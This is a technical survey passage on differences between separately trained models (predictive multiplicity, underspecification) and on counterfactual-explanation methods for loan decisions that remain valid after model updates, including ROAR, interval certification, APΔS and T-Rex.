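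Architecture affected a network's path the most, followed by the optimisation method, while the random start made little difference. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path after switching to the correct labels.

Some similarity is inevitable, because nearly all the networks start with almost equal probabilities for every class and, if training succeeds, end close to the correct labels. But this doesn't explain why they share a path that isn't the shortest route between those two points. One possible explanation is that they all learn easy images first and confusing ones later.

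These results are consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that separate runs make different predictions. If two models agree on 99 percent of images but choose opposite classes on the rest, each with 99 percent confidence, their average distance is only 0.016, compared with 1.15 from equal probabilities to the correct labels. Two networks can therefore follow almost the same path and still disagree about particular images.

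Language models trained with different random seeds can become less alike even as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models trained with five different seeds, at sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. After the first 16 training steps, the models quickly became more similar as they learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, though all of them were getting better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started.

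At the end of training, the models agreed most on common tokens and function words such as "the". They agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

An unusually large KL divergence can also be a sign that a training run went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 410-million-weight Pythia models trained with nine different seeds. Two had a much larger KL divergence from the others, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

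### Equally accurate models, different decisions

For someone applying for a loan, it matters whether another equally accurate model would have made a different decision. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type that are almost as accurate as a reference model f₀. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε },

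where ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set give different predictions for the same person.

A common measure of it is ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction depends on which model in the set one uses. Ambiguity can be high even if any two models usually agree. For example, if 20 models each make mistakes on a different 5 percent of applicants, any two models disagree on just 10 percent. But every applicant gets a wrong answer from one model and a right answer from the other 19, so ambiguity is 100 percent.

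Real models' errors overlap, but ambiguity can still be high. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found ambiguity of up to about 50 percent among models of similar accuracy that differed because of random factors in training, such as the order of the data. A larger Rashomon set didn't always have higher ambiguity, because many of its models could make nearly the same predictions.

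Listing every model in the set is usually impossible. A lender may not need to, because *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a few models gave good estimates of ambiguity if they varied in both their data and settings. In one test, a small set gave nearly the same result as about 2 million models.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that multiplicity is common in noisy tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. Multiplicity also lets developers choose among similarly accurate models. Some researchers search these models for a less discriminatory one, which can reduce unfairness with little loss of accuracy. Others try to make decisions less arbitrary. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) correct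 outlying labels that none of the good models can predict, fix local biases that show up on validation data, and adjust predictions where the models disagree. Developers can then train a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions. This makes decisions more consistent, but decisions about people near the boundary may still depend on how the developers chose to reconcile the models.

### Where the data stop

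Training examples constrain a model's predictions directly at the inputs they contain and indirectly at similar inputs. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on the architecture, the training method and the random starting weights. In the model with two equal features, for example, fitting the data never changes the difference between the two starting weights, so that difference still affects the prediction at (1, 0). Weight decay would gradually remove it, but this preference comes from the training method, not the examples.

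D'Amour and colleagues made this problem widely known under the name "underspecification". A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in practice. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites their work as evidence that models differing only in their seed disagree on individual predictions. It also cites McCoy and colleagues (2020) and Juneja and colleagues (2023) as evidence that such models differ on inputs unlike the training data.

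*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly language models distribute their attention over a text. Among models that tokenize text the same way as Pythia, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when the words were shuffled and 0.60 on random tokens. Agreement fell as the text became less realistic, but this is only indirect evidence, because similar attention doesn't guarantee similar predictions.

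A developer can also exploit this freedom deliberately. Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that one can change a classifier's gradient explanations almost arbitrarily while keeping its predictions on the data the same. A gradient explanation shows which input features matter by measuring how fast the classifier's score changes as each feature changes. Predictions on the data determine these rates only for changes that lead from one realistic input to another, so a developer can alter the rates for all other changes without affecting those predictions.

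In their bank example, the new weights of 400.1 on income and −1000 on tax make gender look unimportant. But a real applicant who earns 1 more also pays 0.4 more tax, so the score changes by 400.1 − 0.4 × 1000 = 0.1, as it did with the old weights. Anders and colleagues therefore proposed removing the part of the explanation that points away from the data manifold. For the bank, this would again show that gender has a much larger effect than a realistic change in income of the same size. For photographs or text, one first has to estimate which changes are realistic.

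Two models with equal test accuracy can therefore differ in how they treat a particular person or an unusual input. To find out whether a retrained model makes the same decisions as the old one, a lender has to run both on the applicants and unusual cases it cares about.

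## Counterfactual explanations that assume a bounded weight change

A counterfactual explanation can tell a rejected loan applicant what would have got the loan approved, but an update to the model can make that advice wrong. Jiang, Lan and colleagues warn in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) that the bank could then be legally liable.

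We find a counterfactual explanation by searching for the changed application x′ that the model approves and that takes the least effort to reach from the original x. Effort is usually the sum of the absolute changes in the features, after we put the features on a common scale. If the model approves applications with a score of at least zero, the closest x′ has a score of exactly zero. If x′ scored higher, the customer could stop slightly short of it and still get the loan. Any update that lowers the score at x′, however slightly, therefore makes the advice wrong.

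For example, suppose the score is x₂ − x₁, where x₁ is debt and x₂ is income, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An applicant with a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.5 has a score of −0.2. Raising income to 0.7 brings the score to zero. If an update then changes the weight on debt from −1 to −1.01, the applicant's score becomes −0.007 and the model rejects the application.

### The bounded-parameter assumption

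Many methods for giving more durable advice assume that the updated model has the same architecture and that its weights w′ satisfy

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ D,

where w is the list of current weights and D is a radius that someone has to choose. A counterfactual x′ is robust in this sense if f(x′; w′) ≥ 0 for every w′ within the radius. If the distance is the largest single change, the allowed weights form a box around w, and each weight can move by up to D regardless of the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls such a set of allowed weights an uncertainty set.

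*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* also defines a stricter version, in which every allowed model must reject the original application. Otherwise, an applicant who changes nothing might still get the loan after a model update.

The worst case is easy to calculate for a linear score w·x. Changing the weight on feature j by Δwⱼ changes the score by Δwⱼxⱼ, so the score falls most when every weight moves by D in the direction that hurts the applicant:

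worst score = w·x − D × (sum of |xⱼ|).

In the example, with D = 0.1, the worst score at (0.7, 0.7) is 0 − 0.1 × 1.4 = −0.14. At (0.7, 0.86) it is 0.16 − 0.1 × 1.56 = 0.004, so every model in the box approves. The applicant has to raise income by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

The choice of distance matters more as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has 100 features, all equal to 1, and D is 0.1. The score can fall by 10 if D limits the largest change to any single weight, by 1 if it limits the Euclidean distance, and by 0.1 if it limits the sum of the absolute changes.

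### ROAR: minimising cost in the worst case

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method of this kind, ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse). It looks for the x′ that minimises

[largest loss at x′ over the allowed weights] + λ × cost(x, x′),

where the loss is low if the model confidently approves x′, and λ sets how much the applicant's effort counts. The algorithm starts from the original application. It finds the allowed weight change that is worst for the current x′, moves x′ a small step to reduce the total, and repeats until the total stops falling.

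For a neural network, ROAR first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the applicant, so the radius limits changes in the linear model's coefficients, not in the network's weights. ROAR doesn't certify its answers either, because it trades worst-case loss against cost and its search may not find the best x′.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR with D = 0.1 on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They trained a second model on corrected credit records, small business loans from a different period, or student data from a different school. The table compares ROAR with a standard method that does not account for model updates.

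| Model and update | Still valid, standard | Still valid, ROAR | Cost, standard | Cost, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, corrected records | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Logistic regression, different period | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Logistic regression, different school | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |
| Neural network, corrected records | 47% | 72% | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Neural network, different period | 52% | 97% | 3.78 | 4.90 |
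| Neural network, different school | 48% | 97% | 10.09 | 21.05 |

ROAR's recommendations stayed valid after model updates much more often than the standard method's, but they usually required larger changes. The one case where they required a smaller change shows that the standard method doesn't always find the closest counterfactual. In that case, another method that ignores updates required a change of only 1.50.

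Upadhyay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much robustness adds to the size of the recommended change, but it is too loose to reassure an applicant, because at 95 percent confidence one of its terms is 1.22 times the largest distance between any two possible inputs. According to *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), the average change that ROAR recommends for a neural network can be longer than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset.

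Part of this cost comes from the algorithm, not the assumption. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compared ROAR with algorithms designed to find the best answer for linear models. On two loan datasets, the total that ROAR is meant to minimise was between 5 percent and about 20 times higher than the optimum when D limited the largest single change. It was between 21 percent and 25 times higher when D limited the sum of the absolute changes.

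Kyaw and colleagues state that their algorithm is optimal for every distance in the family, including Euclidean distance, except the largest single change. Their proof assumes that the worst update puts the whole change into one weight. This is true if D limits the sum of the absolute changes, as in the comparison above, but not if D limits Euclidean distance. With two features equal to 1, reducing one weight by D lowers the score by D, while reducing each weight by D/√2 lowers it by about 1.41D.

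ROAR's inner step is also harder without the linear approximation. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that gradient methods may find only a local maximum of the loss over the allowed weights. An update elsewhere in the box could have a higher loss.

### Interval abstractions: certifying the whole box

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* gives the guarantee that ROAR lacks. It replaces each weight w with the range from w − D to w + D and calculates the range of scores that the network can produce at x′. If the lowest score is at least zero, every model with weights in those ranges approves x′.

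The simplest way to do this is to calculate the range of each unit's signal, one layer at a time. This can overstate the final range because it treats the ranges of later units separately, even when those units receive the same signal. Suppose a signal h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units each copy it exactly, and the network subtracts one copy from the other. Treating the two ranges separately gives a difference between −0.2 and 0.2, but the actual difference is always zero.

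The paper therefore uses mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity when some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU unit gets one variable for its signal and another for whether it is on or off. A solver then finds the lowest possible score for which all the units' signals are consistent. If D limits the Euclidean distance instead, the certificate still holds, since no single weight can then move by more than D. But it will usually be too cautious, because the box also contains models much further than D from the original.

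One can improve an existing method by having it generate more distant counterfactuals until one passes this test. The paper's other algorithm, RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), searches the training data for the example nearest to the applicant that the model approves and that passes the test. It can then search the line between that example and the applicant for a closer point that also passes. RNCE always finds a counterfactual if at least one training example passes.

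The experiments used networks with two small hidden layers. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that remained valid across 15 retrained models, followed by their average distance from the original inputs. The "closest" method looks for the nearest counterfactual without allowing for model updates, and "closest certified" adds the test to that method.

| Dataset | Closest | Closest certified | RNCE | ROAR |
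|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48.5%, 0.009 | 100%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.057 | 100%, 0.877 |
| Reoffending | 25.6%, 0.019 | 99.8%, 0.035 | 100%, 0.039 | 100%, 0.388 |
| Credit | 63.3%, 0.016 | 100%, 0.022 | 100%, 0.040 | 99.3%, 0.199 |
| Home equity loans | 22.0%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.031 | 100%, 0.083 | 100%, 0.454 |

None of the closest uncertified counterfactuals passed the test. The closest certified ones were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far from the original input, but still much closer to it than ROAR's. RNCE's counterfactuals were further away than the closest certified ones but more typical of real applicants, because they came from the training data.

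PROPLACE, a method by Jiang, Lan and colleagues, combines certification with a search among realistic inputs. It keeps a list of models, which at first contains only the current one. It finds the closest realistic x′ for which every model on the list gives the desired outcome, then looks for a model in the box that does not give that outcome for x′. If there is one, PROPLACE adds it to the list and searches again. When no such model remains, PROPLACE certifies x′.

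### The same function can get a different certificate

Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the certificate. In the model v·ReLU(w·x) with w = 1, v = 2 and a radius of 0.1, the incoming weight can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and the outgoing weight from 1.9 to 2.1. At x = 1, the output therefore ranges from 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 to 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31.

A second copy with weights w = 10 and v = 0.2 computes the same function. With the same radius, w ranges from 9.9 to 10.1 and v from 0.1 to 0.3, so the output ranges from 0.99 to 3.03. If the lender approves outputs of at least 1.5, only the first copy gets a certificate, even though both copies give every applicant the same output.

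| Weights (w, v) | Output range with D = 0.1 | Largest radius that keeps the output at or above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.71 to 2.31 | 0.177 |
| (10, 0.2) | 0.99 to 3.03 | 0.049 |
| (√2, √2) | 1.73 to 2.29 | 0.189 |

The certificate therefore depends on which weights are used to represent the function. A lender with the second copy could almost quadruple its certified radius by rescaling to the third, without changing any decisions. But a larger radius doesn't necessarily mean that the advice will stay valid through more retraining, since the copies also respond differently to training. The gradient for v is proportional to w, so one training step with the same learning rate moves v ten times as far in the second copy as in the first.

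A radius relative to each weight's size avoids this problem. If every weight can change by up to 10 percent, the output ranges from 1.62 to 2.42 in all three copies. The drawback is that a weight of zero can't change at all.

### APΔS: sampling models from the box

Certifying a whole box can take a long time. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that deciding whether a box contains both a model that approves x′ and one that rejects it is NP-complete. No known algorithm can therefore solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

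Their alternative, APΔS (Approximate Plausible Δ-Shift), draws n models at random from the box and checks whether they all approve x′. To see how many it needs, suppose that less than a fraction R of the box approves. Each random model then approves with a probability below R, so all n approve with a probability below Rⁿ. To keep this risk at or below 1 − α, where α is the desired confidence, one needs

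Rⁿ ≤ 1 − α, or n ≥ log(1 − α) / log R.

For R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, this gives −6.908 / −0.00501, or about 1,378 models. If all of them approve, we can be 99.9 percent confident that at least 99.5 percent of the models in the box do too.

The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the method can handle much larger networks. But random weight changes mostly cancel out, and the remaining 0.5 percent of the box can contain very bad updates. In the linear model with 100 features equal to 1 and a radius of 0.1, an x′ with a score of 2.5 passes the test about 99 percent of the time, because random models from the box change its score by only about 0.58 (root mean square). The worst model in the box gives it a score of −7.5.

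APΔS can also estimate the largest safe radius. It starts at 0.0001, doubles the radius until some sampled model rejects x′, and then narrows down the radius at which rejections begin. This estimate is never meaningfully smaller than the radius a worst-case method would certify, and it was much larger in Marzari and colleagues' tests.

The next table compares counterfactuals from APΔS with ones that passed the interval test. Marzari and colleagues trained each original model on half the data, then retrained it on the full dataset. Each pair of results gives the share of counterfactuals that the retrained model approved, then their distance from the original inputs.

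| Dataset | Radius assumed | Largest weight change in retraining | Interval test | APΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100%, 0.212 | 100%, 0.077 |
| Air pollution | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100%, 0.059 | 100%, 0.042 |
| Small business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100%, 0.018 | 100%, 0.009 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100%, 0.031 | 94%, 0.028 |

APΔS's counterfactuals required changes that were 10 to 64 percent smaller. In the same tests, only 14 to 78 percent of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid after retraining, partly because many weren't valid for the original model.

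Retraining took the weights outside the box on all four datasets, so neither guarantee applied. Nearly all the counterfactuals remained valid anyway, probably because moving them away from the decision boundary protects against many kinds of update. However, each dataset had only one retrained model.

Repeated testing also weakens the stated confidence. Each test has up to a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing a counterfactual that should fail, so trying 20 candidates could raise the risk to about 2 percent. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore tested the chosen counterfactuals again with fresh samples. On four datasets, between 78 and 99 percent of requests ended with a counterfactual that passed. A counterfactual can fail this test even when the original guarantee holds. If 99.95 percent of the models in the box give the desired prediction, well above the required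 99.5 percent, the counterfactual will still fail a test with 1,378 models about half the time.

### Bounding the change in a distribution of weights

A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* assumes a limit on how far an update can move this distribution, measured by the KL divergence between the new and old weight distributions rather than between their predictions.

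The guarantee follows in two steps. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they can give to any event. An approval probability always lies between 0 and 1, so its average can change by at most this distance when the weight distribution changes. Pinsker's inequality then says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The paper takes a looser first step, which doubles the result:

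new probability ≥ old probability − 2√(KL/2).

If the old probability is 0.95 and the new one has to stay at or above 0.5, the KL divergence can be at most 2 × (0.45/2)² = 0.10125. Dividing 0.45 by 2 is unnecessary, and without it the limit would be four times as large, 0.405.

Even the larger limit lets the weights move only a short distance. Suppose each weight has an independent normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the update shifts their means by a total Euclidean distance r. The KL divergence is then r²/(2s²), so with a limit of 0.10125, r can be at most 0.45s, however many weights there are.

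The experiments used very small updates. They started with a model trained on 95 percent of the data, added 1 percent at a time, and changed only the last layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001. For one counterfactual on breast cancer data, the KL divergence stayed below 0.0005. The new probability was guaranteed to be at least 0.968, and it never fell below 0.997. According to the paper, a meaningful bound requires a small learning rate.

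One advantage of KL divergence over a fixed box is that rescaling a network's weights, and both distributions with them, doesn't change the divergence, so it doesn't change the guarantee either. But the divergence still increases when the distributions move apart along flat directions. In the model with two equal features, shifting the centres from (1, 1) to (6, −4) leaves the average score on every realistic input unchanged, but with s = 0.1 the KL divergence is 2,500.

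The guarantee also applies only to the average over the distribution. If a lender draws one set of weights and uses it for every decision, that model may reject an application that the average approves.

### Where the assumption is reasonable

A limit on the largest weight change is easy to check. After an update, the lender subtracts the old weights from the new ones and finds the largest absolute difference. If it is no more than D, every interval certificate still holds, and the lender doesn't need to keep applicants' data or run the new model on their counterfactuals. If it is more, the lender has to check its earlier advice. A lender could also make the assumption true by keeping every weight within D of its old value during training.

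Interval certificates hold regardless of why the weights changed, even if someone deliberately picks the worst update within the allowed intervals. This is a stronger guarantee than testing on a few retrained models can give, because those models may all happen to change in harmless ways.

Rounding fits the assumption particularly well because its largest error is known in advance. Rounding every weight to two decimal places changes none of them by more than 0.005. Hardware noise also fits if it has a known maximum. Continuing to train the current model on a little new data usually moves the weights only a modest distance, but the lender has to measure that distance.

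### Choosing the radius

Upadhyay and colleagues simply set D to 0.1 in their tests on real data. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* proposes two ways to estimate it. The one for incremental updates is to continue training the model on some new data and record the largest weight change. Over five runs with a tenth of the new data, the average estimate was 0.091 on the credit dataset. With more of the new data, the estimate reached about 0.3 on some datasets.

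Retraining from scratch can move the weights arbitrarily far, so the paper treats D as a setting to tune. The procedure is to retrain several models, generate counterfactuals with a small D, and increase D until all the counterfactuals are valid for every retrained model. On the credit dataset, this gave a radius of only 0.02, even for complete retraining. A radius chosen this way controls how far the counterfactuals stay from the decision boundary and no longer describes how far the weights move. The evidence that the counterfactuals will remain valid comes from the retrained models.

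Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how much the radius depends on the type of update. For APΔS, they continued training each model on a small pool of new data ten times and took the largest weight change as the radius. They also estimated the radius from ten models with different random starts, each trained on a random resample of the data.

| Dataset | Radius from incremental updates | Radius from different random starts |
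|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.0075 to 0.0077 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.0096 to 0.0098 | 0.89 to 0.96 |

With the larger radii, APΔS failed to find a counterfactual in any of 30 attempts. The models were still similar enough that some advice could work for all of them. Changing only the random start altered an average of 4.6 percent of predictions across the study's four datasets. But a box wide enough to contain such models also contains a vast number of others that no training run would produce, and x′ has to receive the desired prediction from nearly all of them.

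## Counterfactual explanations that assume a bounded change in predictions

One can assume that the new model's predictions stay close to the old one's, instead of limiting how far the weights can move. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for tree ensembles. Each decision tree sends an applicant through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 40,000, to an endpoint that holds a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. Retraining can replace many of the questions while barely changing the decisions on the data, so a limit on parameter distance describes the update poorly.

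When Dutta and colleagues left one example out of a set of German credit records and retrained the model, about 27 percent of the counterfactuals from two closest-point methods stopped working.

In 2023, Hamman and colleagues extended the objection to cover neural networks and replaced the limit on the weights with assumptions about predictions.

### Naturally-occurring model change

Let m(x) be the current model's approval probability for an applicant x, and let M(x) be the updated model's. M(x) is random, because nobody knows in advance how retraining will turn out. Hamman and colleagues call a model change naturally occurring if it meets three conditions:

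- At every input, the updated models average to the current one, so E[M(x)] = m(x).
- There is a constant γ such that moving an input a distance r changes any updated model's output by at most γr.
- The variance of M(x) is at most a small constant ν if x lies on the data manifold. Elsewhere it can be larger.

None of these conditions limits how far the weights can move. Together, the averaging condition and the variance limit imply that the expected absolute change in probability, averaged over realistic applicants, is at most √ν. For example, if ν is 0.0016, this average is at most 0.04.

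The model with two equal features fits the variance condition well because its outputs vary between training runs only on unrealistic inputs, such as (1, 0).

### Stability and its guarantee

To judge a counterfactual x, Hamman and colleagues draw k points x₁, …, x_k from a Gaussian distribution around it, with standard deviation σ in every feature, and calculate

Stability = average of [ m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖ ].

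The score is high if the current model predicts approval with high confidence throughout the neighbourhood of x. The subtracted term accounts for how much an updated model's output could drop from xᵢ to x.

Their Theorem 1 states that

Pr( M(x) ≥ Stability − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp( −kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²) ),

where γ_m is the steepness limit for the current model and ε is an allowance for error. If Stability − ε is at least 0.5, the updated model approves x with at least the probability on the right.

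The proof begins with the steepness limit, which implies that M(x) ≥ M(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖ for every sampled point. Averaging over the points gives a lower limit on M(x), but in terms of the unknown updated model. We therefore have to replace M(xᵢ) with m(xᵢ), which introduces an error of

Z = average of [ m(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ) ].

The averaging condition implies that Z is zero on average over all updates and samples. For any one updated model, Z changes only gradually as the sampled points move, and a standard inequality shows that such a function of Gaussian variables is rarely far from its mean. But this mean depends on the updated model and may not be zero. The theorem therefore also requires that |E[Z|M] − E[Z]| be less than some ε′ for every possible M, and that ε be more than 2ε′.

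### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem's result depends heavily on this added condition. E[Z|M] is the average gap between the current model and one updated model over the neighbourhood of x. Since E[Z] is zero, the theorem assumes that this gap is less than ε′ for every possible update.

As σ goes to zero, the neighbourhood shrinks to x and the condition becomes |m(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε′, which implies M(x) ≥ m(x) − ε′ without the theorem. With a larger σ, the theorem is useful because it turns a bound on the average change near x into a bound at x. However, the failure probability in the formula comes only from using k sampled points instead of the whole neighbourhood. It doesn't depend on ν, and the proof never uses the variance bound, which is the only condition that refers to the data manifold.

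*Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, relaxes the added condition. It allows the gap to exceed ε′ with a probability of up to δ, where δ follows from an assumption about how much predictions vary near x. The guarantee therefore depends on the variance again, but it can be modest. Suppose the neighbourhood's average prediction has a standard deviation of 0.04 over the possible updates. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, the gap exceeds 0.1 at most 16 percent of the time. With ε′ = 0.1, ε has to be more than 0.2, so a counterfactual needs a Stability above 0.7 to get a guarantee of about 84 percent.

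The steepness penalty can also make the theorem's guarantee vacuous. Hamman and colleagues used σ = 0.1 and tested the method on HELOC, a set of home equity credit applications with 40 features after processing. With these values, a sampled point is typically 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63, away from x. Since no probability exceeds 1, Stability can reach 0.5 only if γ is at most about 0.8.

Real models are probably steeper than that. On HELOC, the closest counterfactuals were an average Euclidean distance of 0.11 from the original applications. A model whose output rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over that distance has a γ of at least 1.8. The penalty is then about 1.14, which makes Stability negative, so the theorem guarantees only that the new probability is above some negative number. With k = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and both steepness limits at 1.8, the formula puts the chance that this guarantee fails at about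 1 in 15,000, but it cannot fail, because probabilities are never negative.

Hamman and colleagues suggest using the steepness near x instead of a global limit, which helps if the model is fairly flat there. A smaller σ also reduces the penalty, but adding the condition then comes closer to assuming the result.

### Do retrained models average to the original?

The averaging condition is hard to satisfy when a lender replaces its model with one trained from a different random start. At any input, the average prediction over all random starts is the same whichever model the lender deployed first. The deployed model's prediction equals that average only by chance, and every model's prediction can equal it only if all the models make the same prediction.

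In the model with two equal features, suppose the current weights are (6, −4) and the random starting weights average to zero. Retrained models have an average w₁ of 1, so their average output at (1, 0) is 1, while the current model's is 6. This gap doesn't appear on realistic inputs, where the two features are equal.

Counterfactual searches make the problem worse because they pick out points where the current model's probability happens to be higher than retrained models would typically give. The current model gives the closest counterfactual a probability of almost exactly 0.5, so if retrained models' predictions were spread evenly around that value, about half would be above 0.5. In Hamman and colleagues' tests with new random starts, the share was 13.5 percent on HELOC, 26.6 percent on German credit records and 19.7 percent on recordings of fetal heart rates. The average prediction could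 still be 0.5 if a few models gave very high probabilities, but a lower average is a simpler explanation. For example, if the predictions averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 14 percent would be above 0.5.

These figures are for counterfactuals that minimise Euclidean distance. For those that minimise the sum of absolute changes, the shares were between 39 and 75 percent, so the size of the shift depends on the search method.

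Dutta and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the average new probability for x is higher than the stability score they define for x. Retrained models can then give x a lower probability than the current model does, as long as x is far enough from the boundary that the decrease doesn't change its predicted class.

### T-Rex and the relaxed measure

Nobody usually knows γ, so in practice Hamman and colleagues use a version of Stability that doesn't require it:

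relaxed Stability = average of m(xᵢ) − average of |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|.

Suppose m(x) is 0.8 and four sampled points have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.75 and their average difference from 0.8 is 0.1, so the relaxed score is 0.65. The score can never be higher than m(x), so x can pass only if its own probability is high.

The guarantee doesn't hold for the relaxed score. The difference |m(x) − m(xᵢ)| is at most γ‖x − xᵢ‖ and usually much smaller, so a point can pass the relaxed test but fail the original one.

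T-Rex:I starts from any counterfactual and moves it in the direction that increases the relaxed score until the score reaches a threshold τ. T-Rex:NN goes through the nearest approved training examples and returns the first one whose relaxed score reaches τ. The table gives the HELOC results for 50 retrained neural networks. Change is the sum of absolute changes in features scaled from 0 to 1. Typicality is 1 if every counterfactual resembles the data and −1 if none does.

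| Method | Average change | Valid after a new random start | Valid after a new start with 1% less data | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.40 | 38.8% | 35.2% | 0.49 |
| T-Rex:I | 1.02 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 0.38 |
| Stable Neighbor Search | 1.20 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.30 |
| ROAR | 1.69 | 92.6% | 91.2% | 0.41 |
| Nearest approved example | 1.91 | 51.1% | 50.3% | 0.80 |
| T-Rex:NN | 2.50 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 0.92 |

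Counterfactuals from T-Rex:I required about two and a half times as much change from applicants as the closest counterfactuals, but 40 percent less than those from ROAR, which optimises against a bounded change in the weights of a local linear model. Hamman and colleagues chose τ to give high validity, so the smaller change relative to ROAR is more informative than the 98 percent validity.

It's less clear whether the benefit comes from sampling the neighbourhood. A test on German credit records compared relaxed Stability with a simple requirement that m(x) be high. At the same threshold, Stability gave higher validity but required larger changes. At the same average Euclidean distance of 0.76, the simple requirement gave 71 percent validity (with a threshold of 0.9) and Stability gave 67 percent (with a threshold of 0.7). Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving further past the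 boundary.

### Changes aimed at one applicant

No test of the current model m can protect a counterfactual x′ against an update deliberately designed to reject it. Hamman and colleagues prove this with what they call a targeted model change, which replaces m with a model that equals m everywhere except at or around x′, where it outputs 1 − m(x′). The two models agree on nearly every input, so the average distance between their predictions can be arbitrarily small.

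A limit on steepness makes such a dent wider but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the current model gives a probability of 0.9 throughout the area around x′, and γ is 1.8. To lower the probability at x′ to 0.5, the dent has to extend at least 0.4/1.8, or 0.22, in every direction. With 40 features, a region that size may contain no training examples, in which case the dent couldn't be detected from the training data.

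Dutta and colleagues similarly show that for any tree ensemble, there is another that invalidates all of the original ensemble's counterfactuals in a dataset. An interval certificate does cover deliberate changes, as long as each weight stays within its interval.

### Other ways to look for stable advice

RobX, the method of Dutta and colleagues, scores a point by the average prediction around it minus the standard deviation of those predictions. If a counterfactual's score is below τ, RobX moves it step by step towards nearby training examples that pass. For training examples that pass, Dutta and colleagues prove that

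probability of rejection ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²),

where V is the largest standard deviation of the new model's output at any training example. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the limit is 10 percent. It follows from their assumption that the new models' average output is above the score.

On HELOC, they trained tree ensembles on one half of the training data and retrained them on the other. After retraining, 29.5 percent of the counterfactuals from one closest-point method were still valid. Adding RobX raised this to 100 percent but increased the average change from 0.21 to 1.52. When the same method used a target probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, 92.2 percent were valid with a change of only 0.59, although the resulting applications were less typical of real ones.

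*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) introduces Stable Neighbor Search. The method looks near an existing counterfactual for the point with the highest average approval probability along the straight line from the all-zeros input to that point. This favours points where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. The supporting theorem limits only the last layer's weights, and it bounds the change in the model's local slopes rather than the chance of rejection.

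Black and colleagues tested Stable Neighbor Search on 100 retrained networks per experiment. On HELOC, removing one training example while keeping the same starting weights invalidated 55 percent of the counterfactuals closest in Euclidean distance, and changing the random seed invalidated 61 percent. Neither change invalidated any of the counterfactuals produced by Stable Neighbor Search, but their average distance from the original input was 1.71, up from 0.11.

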